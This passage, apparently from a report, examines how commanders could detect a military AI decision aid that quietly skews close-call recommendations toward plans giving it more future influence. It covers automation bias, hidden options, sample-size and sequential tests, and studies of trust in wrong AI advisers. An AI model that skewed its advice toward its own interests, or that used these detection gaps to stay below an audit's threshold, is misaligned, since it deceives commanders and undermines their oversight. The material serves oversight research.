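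This d′ is rough because it comes from pooled averages, and Berger and colleagues found stark differences between datasets in both sensitivity and criterion. It also counts only disagreements, which leaves out the easy cases where the person and the AI were both right. Sensitivity depends on both the person and the task. When the task was to spot fake hotel reviews, unaided participants were right 51% of the time, so they had almost no knowledge of their own to test the AI's advice against. A cadet's skill at catching a mislabelled aircraft therefore gives little indication of how well the same cadet would judge a river crossing.

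Experiments with planted errors can thus give a commander some information about the criterion but little about sensitivity to a skew. Even for the criterion, the figure to use is H rather than the headline figure. If skewed advice looks nearly sound, people will accept it about as often as sound advice, so H is the best predictor of F for a skewed aid. The West Point study estimates F for planted errors fairly well, but its count of rejected correct advice is too doubtful to yield a usable H or d′.

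### What steady reliability does to checking

Some findings should carry over better because they concern what people do before an error occurs. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed many of them in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010). In one experiment from 1993, participants flew a simulated aircraft and managed its fuel while an automated system monitored the engines. They caught about a third of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant and about four-fifths when its reliability kept changing. Lyell and Coiera's later review found the same contrast.

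This probably happens because operators have limited attention. Parasuraman and Manzey found that complacency arises when other tasks compete for the operator's attention, and that it affects experts as well as novices. An operator who also has to manage fuel looks less often at gauges that have needed no correction for half an hour. This drop in checking does not depend on what kind of error comes next. The river aid has an excellent record wherever the staff can check it, and they have plenty of other work, so they will probably check it less and less.

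The West Point task could not produce this effect because the cadets got no feedback on the adviser and so could not build up a record of its performance. Officers who had worked with a good aid for a year might well follow more of its wrong advice than the cadets did. Parasuraman and Manzey also concluded that neither training nor instructions could prevent automation bias, which seems to conflict with Kahn and colleagues' suggestion that West Point's training explains the cadets' low error rate. Both could be right if training helps people with an unfamiliar aid but its effect fades as the aid becomes familiar. Nobody appears to have tested that on officers.

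When an aid fails at random, high reliability usually makes up for the complacency it causes. Suppose one aid is wrong 12 times in 100 and its users catch 80% of the errors, so two or three get through. Another is wrong twice in 100, and its users have grown complacent and catch only a third, but it is still safer because just over one error gets through. This comparison depends on someone being able to count the errors. A skewed aid's tilted recommendations are recorded as successes, so users come to trust it as they would a highly reliable aid, without the protection that high reliability normally brings.

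Complacency also affects the two kinds of error differently. If the officer in the worked example became complacent and accepted everything unread, their acceptance of blatant errors would rise from 20% to 100%, but their acceptance of skewed advice would rise only from 86% to 100%, because reading it was not helping much. For skewed advice, complacency probably does more damage at the next step of detection, because officers who have stopped reading the recommendations closely will not remember that the last five close calls all went to the plan with the central pool.

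Checking a skewed aid also discourages further checking. Catching a planted error gives an operator a reason to keep looking, but an officer who spends an hour recalculating the river plan and finds nothing wrong concludes that the hour was wasted.

### Options that never appear

An aid can also distort a decision through what it leaves out. *The Triage Trap* (Talbert, 2026) argues that this differs from automation bias, in which a commander sees several plausible targets and gives too much weight to the one the system recommends. In the triage trap, the system filters out the alternatives before the commander sees them, and the commander can only approve the single target on the screen. Talbert does not count the Patriot shootdowns of 2003 as an example of the trap, because the crews could see the evidence against the system's classification and gave it too little weight.

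Talbert, a US Army Reserve officer and data scientist, describes a training exercise in which an AI system watched a hotel's surveillance cameras for a particular person. The person left by a side exit, head lowered and lightly disguised. The system moved that camera's feed down its list and moved up feeds with more confident matches, without raising a false alarm or naming the wrong person. The analysts found the person only because another sensor later suggested that someone had left the building, which prompted one of them to rewind the footage and recognise an uneven walk. Talbert offers this single anecdote, in an opinion article, as an illustration and not as proof. In this case, discovering the omission took a source of information outside the system.

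The river aid could work in the same way. Suppose it generates twenty plans, shows the staff the best three, all of which pool the artillery, and ranks those three correctly. An officer who checks the ranking will rightly agree with it. H and F do not apply to the other seventeen plans, because nobody can accept or refuse a plan they have not seen.

The advice in the aircraft task could not leave out an option, because there were only two possible answers and participants always knew both. Other research on automation does cover omission errors, which are closer to the case of a plan missing from a list. But the event the operator misses in those experiments usually shows up somewhere else, such as on a gauge or radar screen, where a diligent operator can find it. A missing plan does not appear on any display, so the officer has to know what the list should contain to notice the omission.

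Experienced officers will sometimes notice what an aid has left out. Someone who has planned a dozen river crossings would probably ask why none of the three plans gives the brigades their own supplies. This experience helps much less when an aid sorts thousands of detections and shows the top forty, because nobody expects any particular detection to rank forty-first.

### When a habit of checking would help

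There is a good case that the difference between the two kinds of error matters less than this section has suggested. An officer who habitually checks advice does not need to suspect a particular cause of error. Recalculating fuel consumption by hand exposes a wrong figure equally well whether it came from a software fault, a typing mistake or a hidden goal. If some people check more than others whatever the task, then people who catch planted errors should also be better at noticing a consistent skew, and the trust research would help predict whether officers would notice subtly misaligned advice.

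This is right for some skews. Suppose an aid consistently overstates how much fuel a convoy needs by 15%, which steers the staff toward plans that keep supplies at headquarters. A logistics officer who compares the estimates with what the trucks burned will find the discrepancy within weeks. The check works because the officer has information that the aid did not supply, and because 15% is large compared with the ordinary variation between convoys.

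Checking also limits how far an aid can skew its advice before someone objects. In the worked example, the officer accepts 86% of the advice that is nearly indistinguishable from sound advice, but only 61% when d′ rises to 1. Careful officers would therefore keep a skew small, even if they never suspected one. A headquarters where nobody checks could accept much worse plans.

The habit helps much less in the river case. An officer who recalculates the expected losses from the aid's data will get the same answer. One who gathers independent data may find that the two plans' losses differ by 2%, but no estimate of combat losses is accurate to within 20%. Even an officer who got the losses exactly right could miss the problem, because the skew is in how much authority the brigade commanders keep, which is not part of the loss estimate. To notice the skew, someone at headquarters would need to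 have decided beforehand that this authority was worth protecting, and roughly how much of it.

Even then, checking recommendations one at a time might be the wrong method. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) distinguish real-time oversight, which means correcting individual outputs, from systemic oversight, which means watching how a system behaves over many tasks. Their medical examples are a radiologist who corrects an error in one patient's report and a system designer who monitors whether the model's performance is drifting. They assign unfairness between groups to longer-term monitoring because it concerns many decisions taken together. For example, a bank's AI lending tool might give a plausible reason for each refusal and still refuse one group far too often.

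A skew in military advice has the same form. The planted-error experiments put participants in the radiologist's position, so a cadet who does well in them has not shown an ability to do the designer's job. Gaube and colleagues also stress that an organisation has to assign oversight to particular people and train them for it. The major who checks each ranking on the night shift is doing real-time oversight. Unless the corps has assigned someone else to compare a year of rankings, even diligent checking by the major will produce only separate judgements that each plan was acceptable.

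## How many recommendations would it take to see a skew?

A year of rankings can reveal a skew only if it contains enough close calls. Even a fair aid will sometimes favour one kind of plan for weeks by chance, just as a fair coin sometimes lands heads seven times in ten. The number of close calls a headquarters needs depends mostly on the size of the skew, and detecting a small skew takes many.

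### The basic calculation

Suppose the corps counts only the river aid's close calls. For each one, a clerk records whether the aid ranked the self-serving plan first, meaning the plan that gives the aid more to do later. A fair aid would do this in 50% of close calls, and the skewed one does it in 60%. The clerk does not need to know how any plan turned out.

The formula for the number of cases comes from NIST's *Sample sizes required*, part of a statistics handbook by the US standards institute, which applies it to defective products on a factory line:

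n = [(z₁₋α √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + z₁₋β √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / δ]²

Here p₀ is the fair rate (0.5), p₁ is the skewed rate (0.6) and δ is the gap between them (0.1). If the corps accepts a 5% chance of wrongly flagging a fair aid as skewed, z₁₋α is 1.645. If it wants an 80% chance of detecting a skewed aid (80% power), z₁₋β is 0.842. The test is one-sided because the corps is looking only for a lean toward the self-serving plan.

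The numerator is 1.645 × 0.5 + 0.842 × 0.49, or about 1.235. Dividing by 0.1 and squaring gives 152.5, so the corps needs 153 close calls. If the skewed aid favours itself in only 55% of close calls, the corps needs 617. Halving the skew roughly quadruples the number needed because the formula divides by the square of the skew.

These figures are slightly too low because the formula treats a count of whole cases as a smooth curve. NIST's correction adds 1/δ, which raises them to 163 and 637. With 163 close calls, the corps should raise the alarm if the aid favoured itself 93 times or more. A fair aid would do so about 82 times on average and the skewed one about 98, so detecting the skew depends on a difference of about 16 decisions out of 163.

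The number of cases needed to detect real AI bias varies just as widely. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026) calculated how many essays it took to show that a language model consistently marked too high or too low. On one set of essays, where the models marked about a point too low, the median was five. On another set, one combination of model and prompt needed 515 essays because the average bias was small compared with the variation from essay to essay. In one case, even the whole sample was not enough to show the bias. An aid that skews its advice only on close calls is much more like the second set.

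### What would a fair aid do?

The 50% figure is an assumption. When two plans look equal, the one with pooled artillery might be better slightly more often, so a fair aid would recommend it 55% of the time. If the corps tested this aid against a 50% benchmark using 617 close calls, it would have about an 80% chance of wrongly concluding that the aid was skewed.

The corps therefore has to estimate the fair rate, for instance by asking experienced planners to rank similar pairs of plans without seeing the aid's choice. The planners' rate is itself subject to chance, so the test needs more cases:

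n per group = [(z₁₋α √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + z₁₋β √(p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁))) / δ]²

where p̄ is the average of the two rates. For 50% against 60%, this gives 305 close calls ranked by the aid and 305 by the planners. For 50% against 55%, it gives 1,233 of each. Not knowing the fair rate therefore costs about four times as many rankings in total.

Good comparison groups are also hard to find. Planners who have worked with the aid for a year may have come to share its skew. Plans from before the aid arrived reflect older doctrine and equipment, and a second vendor's aid might have learned the same skew from similar data. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, notes that the number of US strikes in Iraq and Syria that Maven's algorithms aided remains classified. People outside the military therefore cannot even sort those strikes into aided and unaided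 ones.

Another approach is to experiment on the aid itself. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) tested seven language models from 2025 on pairs of job, loan or university applications that differed in one attribute, such as the applicant's religion. A model unaffected by that attribute should change its decision about equally often in each direction, so the fair rate is known in advance. With between 766 and 2,500 pairs for each attribute, the study found biases of about 1.5 to 6 percentage points that the models mostly did not mention in their stated reasoning. For example, Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans 3.7 points more often when the application mentioned a minority religion.

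The corps could describe the same pooled-artillery plan twice, once with the aid reallocating the shells and once with a human logistics cell doing it. If the aid ranks the plan higher when the aid has the job, the quality of the plan cannot explain the difference. The corps could produce thousands of these cases in a few days, but they would be artificial, and the aid might recognise them as a test.

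### Close calls are rare and come in groups

If the aid ranks ten sets of options a day and one in twenty is a close call, the corps gets one close call every two days. Collecting 153 of them would take 3,060 recommendations and about ten months, and collecting 617 would take well over three years.

The corps also has to separate the close calls from the rest. If it tested every recommendation together, a ten-point skew in 5% of them would shrink to half a point overall, and detecting it would take about 62,000 recommendations. Someone should decide which calls are close before looking at the aid's ranking, preferably using estimates that the aid did not produce. Otherwise, an aid that inflated the score of the plan it was skewed toward could make a close call look like an easy one, and that call would be left out of the test.

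The formulas so far also assume that each case is independent of the others. But ten close calls from the same river crossing share the same terrain, the same enemy and many of the same estimates. If the aid preferred central supply on Monday because the roads were bad, it will probably prefer it on Wednesday for the same reason. Survey statisticians correct for this by calculating how many independent cases a clustered sample is worth:

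effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the number of cases in each cluster and ρ is the correlation between cases in the same cluster, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). With ten close calls per operation and a correlation of 0.3, the divisor is 3.7, so 153 close calls give as much information as about 41 independent ones. The corps would need about 566 close calls to match 153 independent ones.

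Collecting more cases from the same operation soon adds little information. No matter how many cases an operation produces, together they provide no more information than 1/ρ independent cases, which is 3.3 when the correlation ρ is 0.3. To get the equivalent of 153 independent close calls, the corps would have to record at least 46 operations, even if each one produced hundreds of recommendations. Few headquarters run that many operations in a year, outside of exercises.

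### Errors that lean one way

For some advice, someone later learns the right answer, such as how much fuel a convoy burned or whether a vehicle was a tank. The corps can then look at which way the aid's known errors lean.

Suppose the AI's advice contains 20 known errors, and 15 of them favoured keeping control at headquarters. If each error were equally likely to go either way, 15 or more would favour headquarters only about 2% of the time (21,700 in 1,048,576), so even these 20 cases would be decent evidence of a skew.

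The aid's overall accuracy could look normal throughout. If the 20 errors came from 400 recommendations, the aid was right 95% of the time, just as it would have been if the errors had split ten and ten. When an aid can barely distinguish the better option from the worse, a skew may change only the direction of its errors and not their number, and then no amount of accuracy data would reveal it. If the skew adds errors, accuracy will fall, but the corps will notice only if it knows quite precisely how accurate the aid should be.

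Twenty errors is still a small sample. At least 15 would have to lean the same way to pass a 5% test, and an aid whose errors truly leaned one way 75% of the time would reach that number only about 62% of the time. If the true rate were 60%, the corps would again need 153 cases, this time all known errors. An even split may also be the wrong benchmark, since designers sometimes build in a lean deliberately. A missile-warning system, for example, may be set to give more false alarms so that it misses fewer missiles.

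### How often anyone learns the outcome

Battle damage assessment, in which analysts judge from imagery and other intelligence what a strike did, is the closest thing to a routine outcome check in targeting. GAO, the congressional audit office, reported in *Operation Desert Storm* (1997) that the Defense Intelligence Agency assessed damage on only 357 of the 862 strategic targets with strike data from the 1991 Gulf War, or 41%. In most cases nobody verified the result on the ground or updated it after the war. Several aircraft had often bombed the same point before anyone assessed it, so for most targets GAO could not tell which aircraft or bomb had done the damage.

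Later wars had similar problems. GAO's *Military Operations* (2004) reports that in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, damage assessment could not keep up with the bombing. US Central Command normally had three to five full-time assessors and increased that number to about 60, still a fraction of what it estimated it needed. Commanders wanted to judge the wider effects of their strikes on the enemy, but went back to counting destroyed targets when operations moved too fast.

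Sensors have improved a great deal since, but in the 2026 war with Iran much of the damage was underground. A month in, after strikes on more than 10,000 targets, US intelligence could confirm the destruction of only about a third of Iran's missiles, according to five sources cited in *U.S. can only confirm about a third of Iran's missile arsenal destroyed* (Stewart, Ali and colleagues, 2026). Estimates of the original stockpile ranged from 2,500 to around 6,000, and one senior official doubted that there would ever be an accurate number. For targets above ground, however, Mark Cancian, a retired Marine colonel, told The Washington Times (2026) that drones can give "pretty good" assessments where one side controls the air.

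If 5% of an aid's recommendations are wrong and analysts check 41% of them, the corps needs about 980 recommendations to collect 20 known errors, and about 7,500 to collect 153. This assumes analysts choose what to check at random. In the Gulf War, Central Command asked for assessments of the targets that interested its commanders most, and GAO called it "unknowable" whether these were representative. If an aid influenced which results analysts checked, the sample could leave out the errors the corps was looking for.

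Damage assessment is also too narrow for the corps's question, because it can establish that a bridge fell but not whether a different target would have been a better choice. The river staff never see how the rejected plan would have gone, so they cannot say which rankings were errors. The direction-of-error test suits vehicle labels and fuel estimates, but for courses of action the corps has to count choices and deal with the problem of the fair rate.

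### Picking the direction in advance

The 2% figure holds only if the corps chose the direction before it looked at the errors. Suppose a staff officer instead searches the same 20 errors for any lean, such as toward headquarters, air power, one manufacturer's munitions, or acting early. If the officer checks 20 unrelated directions, there is about a 34% chance that 15 or more of a fair aid's errors will lean the same way in at least one of them. The chance is about 57% if the officer would also have noticed a lean the opposite way.

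One remedy is to demand stronger evidence. A Bonferroni correction divides the 5% risk among 20 directions, leaving 0.25% for each, which raises the threshold from 15 errors in 20 to 17. When there is plenty of data, this is less of an obstacle than one might expect. The number of close calls needed to detect a 60% rate rises from 153 to about 330. The other remedy is to use one part of the record to find a suspicious direction and a later part to test it.

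Arcuschin and colleagues had a language model read only 30 applications per task and propose attributes that might sway decisions, without seeing any of the tested models' answers. They then corrected for the number of attributes tested. To check the method, they instructed one model to be biased in specific ways and to conceal it, and the method detected 85% of these biases.

But it can test only the biases that a person or a model proposes. A corps could struggle to think of "plans that give the aid more to do" as a category, since its logs will be organized by terrain, unit and expected losses. Without that category, nobody would count those plans, and collecting more recommendations would not reveal the skew.

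### Testing a record that grows every day

A headquarters would prefer to check as it goes rather than wait ten months to run a single test. But if an analyst repeats an ordinary 5% test every morning and stops at the first alarm, each test adds another chance of a false alarm, and the analyst will eventually flag even a fair aid as skewed.

*Sequential Method of Sampling for Deciding Between 2 Courses of Action* (Wald, 1945) describes sequential testing, which solves this by adding cases until the evidence is strong enough to decide, with the risks of the two possible mistakes fixed beforehand. For the river aid, the analyst starts with a score of 1. Each time the aid favours the self-serving plan, the analyst multiplies the score by 1.2, because that choice is 0.6/0.5 times as likely from the skewed aid as from a fair one. Each time it favours the other plan, the analyst multiplies by 0.8,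 which is 0.4/0.5. If the score reaches 16 (the 80% power divided by the 5% risk), the analyst flags the aid as skewed. If it falls to 0.21 (20% divided by 95%), the analyst clears the aid.

By Wald's approximations, a sequential test for a 60% skew takes about 95 close calls on average if the aid is skewed and about 66 if it is fair, compared with 153 for the fixed test. For a 55% skew, the averages are about 380 and 270, compared with 617. Some runs will take longer than the fixed test. The analyst also has to choose which skew to look for, because a test designed for 60% would miss a 55% skew nearly two times in three.

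The encyclopedia entry *Sequential probability ratio test* credits Spiegelhalter and colleagues with showing that this kind of monitoring could have helped identify Harold Shipman, an English family doctor who murdered patients over many years, well before he was caught. The corps would lack the advantages of monitoring doctors, where a death is a clear event and other doctors' death rates provide a comparison.

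Newer methods do not require the auditor to guess the size of the skew. *Global Sequential Testing for Multi-Stream Auditing* (Bharti, Pal and Sulam, 2026) describes one based on betting. The auditor starts with one unit of imaginary money and, before each case, bets part of it on which way the system will lean, using only earlier cases to decide. If the system has no skew, the bets make no money on average, and the chance that the money ever grows twentyfold is at most 5%. The auditor can therefore check every day and raise the alarm as soon as the money reaches 20 units.

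### One officer's record and the organisation's

An officer who works one shift in three on a six-month tour sees about 30 of the headquarters' roughly 90 close calls. A fair aid would recommend the self-serving plan in 15 of them, and the skewed aid would recommend it in 18. Three extra recommendations in six months would be very hard to notice, even with a written tally.

The table gives the chance that a one-sided 5% test would detect the skew from six months of records, assuming that every case is independent and the fair rate is known to be 50%.

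| Records tested | Close calls | Chance of detecting a 60% rate | Chance of detecting a 55% rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One officer | 30 | 29% | 14% |
| One headquarters | 90 | 54% | 20% |
| Ten headquarters with the same aid | 900 | Over 99% | 90% |

The first row shows the best an individual officer could do. It assumes an officer who recognises every close call, classifies each plan correctly, forgets nothing and knows what to count. Even this officer would miss the larger skew about seven times in ten. The West Point cadets' resistance to planted errors is therefore little guide to this step, because care cannot add information to 30 cases. An officer who tested the 30 cases and found no skew should not be reassured, either. *Toward Sufficient Statistical Power in Algorithmic Bias Assessment* (2025), which deals with software that predicts students' results, makes the same point about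 small samples and suggests pooling data from several sites.

Pooling works much less well if the cases are correlated. With ten close calls per operation and a correlation of 0.3, the ten headquarters' chance of detecting a 60% rate falls only to about 93%, but their chance of detecting a 55% rate falls from 90% to about 47%. High volume does not solve this. Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026) cites a Washington Post report that US forces struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war. If 50 of those had been close calls in a single cluster with the same correlation, they would have provided about as much information as three independent cases.

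The number of recommendations needed also depends on how widely the skew is spread. Bharti and colleagues simulated 250 streams of data, which could stand for different headquarters or different kinds of decision. When three-quarters of the streams were skewed, a test that multiplied their evidence together detected the skew within about 50 rounds. When only a handful were skewed, the same test had still not detected it after 1,000 rounds, because the many fair streams outweighed the few skewed ones. A test that combined this method with a simple average did nearly as well as the best method in both situations. A corps that multiplied together the evidence from river crossings and thousands of vehicle labels could miss a skew in the river crossings for the same reason.

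Very large pools create the opposite problem. With 100,000 close calls, a rate of 50.5% would be statistically significant, but a slightly wrong estimate of the fair rate could easily explain it. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026) therefore tests whether a bias exceeds a set tolerance instead of whether it is exactly zero. A military might decide in advance to act on any rate above, say, 53%.

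Detecting a skew this way depends on compatible records. GAO found that Central Command received mission reports in at least 23 formats during the war in Afghanistan, and staff had to reconcile them by hand. Putting many headquarters on one system, as the US military has done with Maven, should make a common log easier to keep. The log would have to store every option the aid displayed, its ranking, the model version and who would control later decisions under each plan. The count would also restart with each new model. If the vendor replaced the model every three months, one headquarters would get about 45 close calls from each version. Ten would together get about 450, enough to detect a 60% rate but not a 55% rate.

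An individual officer can still offer a suspicion about what to count, which the log cannot provide. The major who was bothered by the river plan has far too few cases to prove anything, but could tell an analyst to look for plans that give the aid more to do. The analyst would have to leave out the cases that gave the major the idea and test it on the rest. Bharti and colleagues mention similar work by Dai and colleagues, who use individual reports of harm to test, as the reports arrive, whether an AI system is harming a particular group.

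## Do people stop following an adviser that keeps misleading them?

Most officers will judge a decision aid by working with it rather than by running a statistical test, and will rely on it more or less depending on how good its advice seems. If their impressions were accurate, they might start to discount a skewed aid long before anyone could prove the skew. Experiments suggest that people adjust to an AI adviser's record when someone tells them the right answers afterwards, but barely adjust without that feedback, even when the adviser is wrong every time.

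### Four experiments with a known record

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants answered 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, and said how confident they were in each answer. One question was whether a billiard ball is smoother than the Earth scaled down to the same size. Students got only about half of the questions right, no better than guessing. Each participant then discussed five of the questions with a chatbot that the researchers had instructed to argue for a particular answer, whether or not it was correct. After each conversation, the participant answered the question again.

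In the first four conversations, the adviser argued for the right answer every time with some participants, twice with others and never with the rest. It agreed with each participant's original answer twice and disagreed twice, so participants couldn't judge it by how often it agreed with them. In the fifth conversation, it disagreed with every participant, and Jones and colleagues counted how many switched to its answer. In some conditions, participants learned the right answer after each conversation.

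| Experiment | Participants learned the right answers | Fifth question | Followed an adviser that had always been right | Followed one that had been right half the time | Followed one that had always been wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (123 students) | Yes | One they were unsure about | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 (128 students) | No | One they were unsure about | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 (106 of 420 students) | Yes | One they had confidently got right | 67% | Not tested | 21% |
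| 3 (97 of 420 students) | No | One they had confidently got right | 38% | Not tested | 48% |
| 4 (140 adults with an AI adviser) | Yes | One they were confident about | 90% | 55% | Not tested |

The third experiment is the cleanest test of feedback because it assigned feedback at random, whereas the first two ran at different times. It was also the one in which the adviser had the hardest time persuading people, because participants' own answers to the fifth question were correct and their average confidence was 95%. Everyone who switched therefore gave up a correct answer. With feedback, 67% switched if the adviser had been right on all four earlier questions, and 21% if it had been wrong on all four. Without feedback, 38% switched after four right answers and 48% after four wrong ones. That difference is not statistically significant, so without feedback the adviser's record had no measurable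 effect on whether people followed it.

The other 217 students in that experiment saw a one-line message stating the AI's answer instead of having a conversation. These hints persuaded 17% of people overall, compared with 42% for conversations, but feedback mattered in the same way. People who got feedback followed hints from a reliable source 25% of the time and from an unreliable one 6% of the time, compared with 19% and 16% without feedback. Maven offers both forms of advice, since it ranks weapons in a list and has a language model that answers questions.

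These results may understate how persuasive a current model would be. The first three experiments used GPT-4.5, a model from early 2025, which sometimes conceded that the participant was right. When it conceded, it persuaded only 8% of people who had disagreed with it, compared with 71% otherwise. The fourth experiment used GPT-5, which did not concede in any of its 702 conversations.

### What a good record does

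Feedback protected people from the bad adviser, but it seems to have made them more vulnerable to the good one. In the third experiment, the adviser with the perfect record argued for a false answer in the fifth conversation. It persuaded 67% of the people who had received feedback on how well it had done, and 38% of those who hadn't. Each group had only about 50 people, but a 29-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance. The people who received feedback had learned that the adviser was right all four times, and that two of their own four confident answers were wrong.

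The corps staff are in much the same position, because they get feedback mainly on the advice that the river aid gets right. The better they know this record, the more weight they are likely to give the aid on close calls, where its advice is skewed. Feedback that mainly covers an aid's sound advice could therefore be worse than no feedback.

However, people relied heavily on the AI even before it had a record. In the first conversation of the fourth experiment, the AI persuaded 83% of the participants who disagreed with it, while human advisers persuaded 50%. After giving four right answers, the AI persuaded 90%, which was not a significant rise. An exploratory comparison that adjusted for how often the adviser argued for the truth did show a rise, from 74% to 90%. Human advisers gained almost nothing from a perfect record, possibly because they often could not explain the right answer convincingly.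 Jones and colleagues conclude that people start with high trust in language models and lose it only when they see evidence of errors.

### Doubting an adviser and still following it

Participants in the first experiment who had the always-wrong adviser rated its reliability 2.5 out of 7 on average, but 61% still sided with it on the fifth question. This is especially odd because, on a question with two options, an adviser that is always wrong is as useful as one that is always right, since the listener can pick the other answer.

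Part of the explanation is that participants had even less faith in themselves. Their average confidence in their own answer was 21%, and Jones and colleagues estimate that about 40% would have switched by chance. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper on AI advice in pathology, cites a 1992 finding by Lee and Moray that people weigh their trust in a machine against their confidence in their own judgement. A logistics officer may similarly use the aid's ammunition forecasts despite thinking they are poor, because the alternative is to guess.

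A well-made argument also shifts attention from the adviser's history to the question at hand. In the third experiment, participants who knew that the adviser had been wrong four times still gave in to it 21% of the time in conversation, but only 6% of the time when it offered a bare hint. The ratings may also have been low because participants filled in the questionnaire after learning the answer to the fifth question. They may have trusted the adviser more when they were deciding than when they were rating it.

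The second experiment, which gave no feedback, is more informative about the three steps of detection. During the first four conversations, the always-wrong adviser persuaded 53% of the people who had disagreed with it, compared with 83% for the always-right one, so participants were resisting some of the false arguments. Afterwards they estimated that the always-wrong adviser had made more mistakes, but on the fifth question they followed it as readily as the always-right one. They had noticed some poor advice, which is the first step, without treating it as a pattern that should change how they used the adviser. Jones and colleagues suggest that people were confident enough to keep their own answer, but not confident enough to conclude that the adviser was unreliable.

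Even the first step depended on how confident people were. Pooling all four experiments, Jones and colleagues estimate that the AI was about 17 percentage points more persuasive when it argued for the truth among people who were 90% sure of their original answer, but only about one point more persuasive among people who were 50% sure. Officers choosing between two nearly equal river plans are almost certain to be unsure, so any difference in quality between sound and unsound arguments would help them little.

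Participants also had trouble telling why the adviser was wrong. Those who had seen the always-wrong adviser fail repeatedly rated the true explanation, that someone had instructed it to mislead them, only slightly higher (5.9 out of 7) than the explanation that it was making mistakes (5.7).

### How people judge human advisers without feedback

Jones and colleagues had expected some learning without feedback, because earlier studies of human advice had found it. In experiments that Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000) reported in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, people estimated the dates of historical events with the help of advisers. They came to rely more on the better advisers, although nobody told them the right dates. They could pick up clues from the advice itself. For example, an adviser who dates the US constitution to 1450 knows little history, and one who gives a range of 900 years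 doesn't know the date.

Pescetelli and Yeung (2020), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, proposed that people use their own confidence as a substitute for feedback. Someone who is sure of an answer will trust the adviser more when the adviser agrees. This works as long as the person's confident answers are usually right.

Jones and colleagues removed this clue by choosing questions on which each participant had been confidently wrong as often as confidently right. Agreement with a participant's confident answers was therefore no guide to an adviser's quality, so their result without feedback comes from an unusually hard test. An experienced officer's confident judgements are presumably right much more than half the time, so an aid that was wrong about everything would soon contradict things the officer knew and lose credibility.

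However, an officer who judged the river aid by how well it matched their confident opinions would trust it more every month. Its advice matches experienced officers' judgment whenever one plan is clearly better, which is when they feel sure, and departs from their interests only when they have no firm view.

### What people learn from a failure they can see

Research on industrial automation shows that one obvious failure can make people less likely to follow wrong advice later. In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012), 88 engineering students ran a simulated spacecraft life-support system with an aid that diagnosed faults. For half of them, the aid's first diagnosis was wrong. The aid then gave 5 or 20 correct diagnoses before giving every student a wrong one. Nine of the 44 students who had never seen the aid fail followed this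 wrong diagnosis, compared with two of the 44 who had.

The early failure affected checking for longer than it affected trust. The students' trust in the aid recovered after about 20 correct diagnoses, but they went on checking 97% of the readings needed to verify each diagnosis, compared with 92% for students who had seen no failure. In Jones and colleagues' study, doubts about the adviser did not always reduce reliance, whereas these students stayed cautious even after most of their doubt had gone. That is encouraging for a headquarters, but the session lasted only about two hours, and the students found out about the failure almost at once because a wrong repair left the warning light on.

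Some students opened the readings without taking them in. Of the 11 who followed the final wrong diagnosis, 5 had opened every reading that contradicted it, and 4 of those 5 could not correctly report what they had seen. Similarly, a log can record that a staff officer opened the aid's loss estimates, but not whether the officer thought about them.

People can also learn a narrow lesson from a failure. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), trained 23 students on a similar simulation. During training, about half of them saw the aid fail to raise an alarm for two of the ten faults, while the others only heard that it could fail. When the aid later missed a fault in the main session, 80% of the students who had only heard the warning missed it too, compared with 18% of those who had experienced a miss. The aid then gave everyone a false diagnosis,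 and 74% followed it, with no real difference between the groups. Experiencing missed alarms had taught students to watch for them, but it did not make them check diagnoses.

The samples are small. If the pattern holds for officers, staff who caught the river aid in an obvious mistake, such as labelling a fuel truck as a missile launcher, would probably check its vehicle labels more carefully but might go on accepting its ranking of plans as before.

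Visible errors can also lead people to reject the better aid. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) notes that a few visible errors can reduce trust in an algorithm more than the evidence warrants, even when the algorithm outperforms people. Staff might therefore abandon an unskewed aid after two obvious mistakes and switch to a skewed one whose mistakes they don't see.

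### Does expert knowledge protect people?

The students in these experiments knew little that could help them check the advice. *Automation Bias in Mammography*, a widely cited 2023 study by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, tested 27 radiologists, who knew a great deal. They rated how suspicious each of 50 mammograms looked, using a standard scale called BI-RADS. A supposed AI system suggested a rating for each mammogram. Its first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

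| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The most senior group had more than 15 years of experience on average, according to *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from RSNA, the radiological society that published the study. When the AI's suggestion was wrong, experience more than doubled the radiologists' accuracy, but even the most senior group made the wrong call more than half the time.

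Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, points out that the AI was simulated, that it was wrong far more often than systems in clinical use, and that no patient depended on the readings. The study therefore shows that radiologists are susceptible to bad advice, but not how often it would mislead them at work. The comparison is also between right and wrong suggestions, not between wrong suggestions and unaided reading, so part of the gap reflects how much the right suggestions helped. Because every radiologist saw the ten correct suggestions first, the study cannot show how much that good start contributed.

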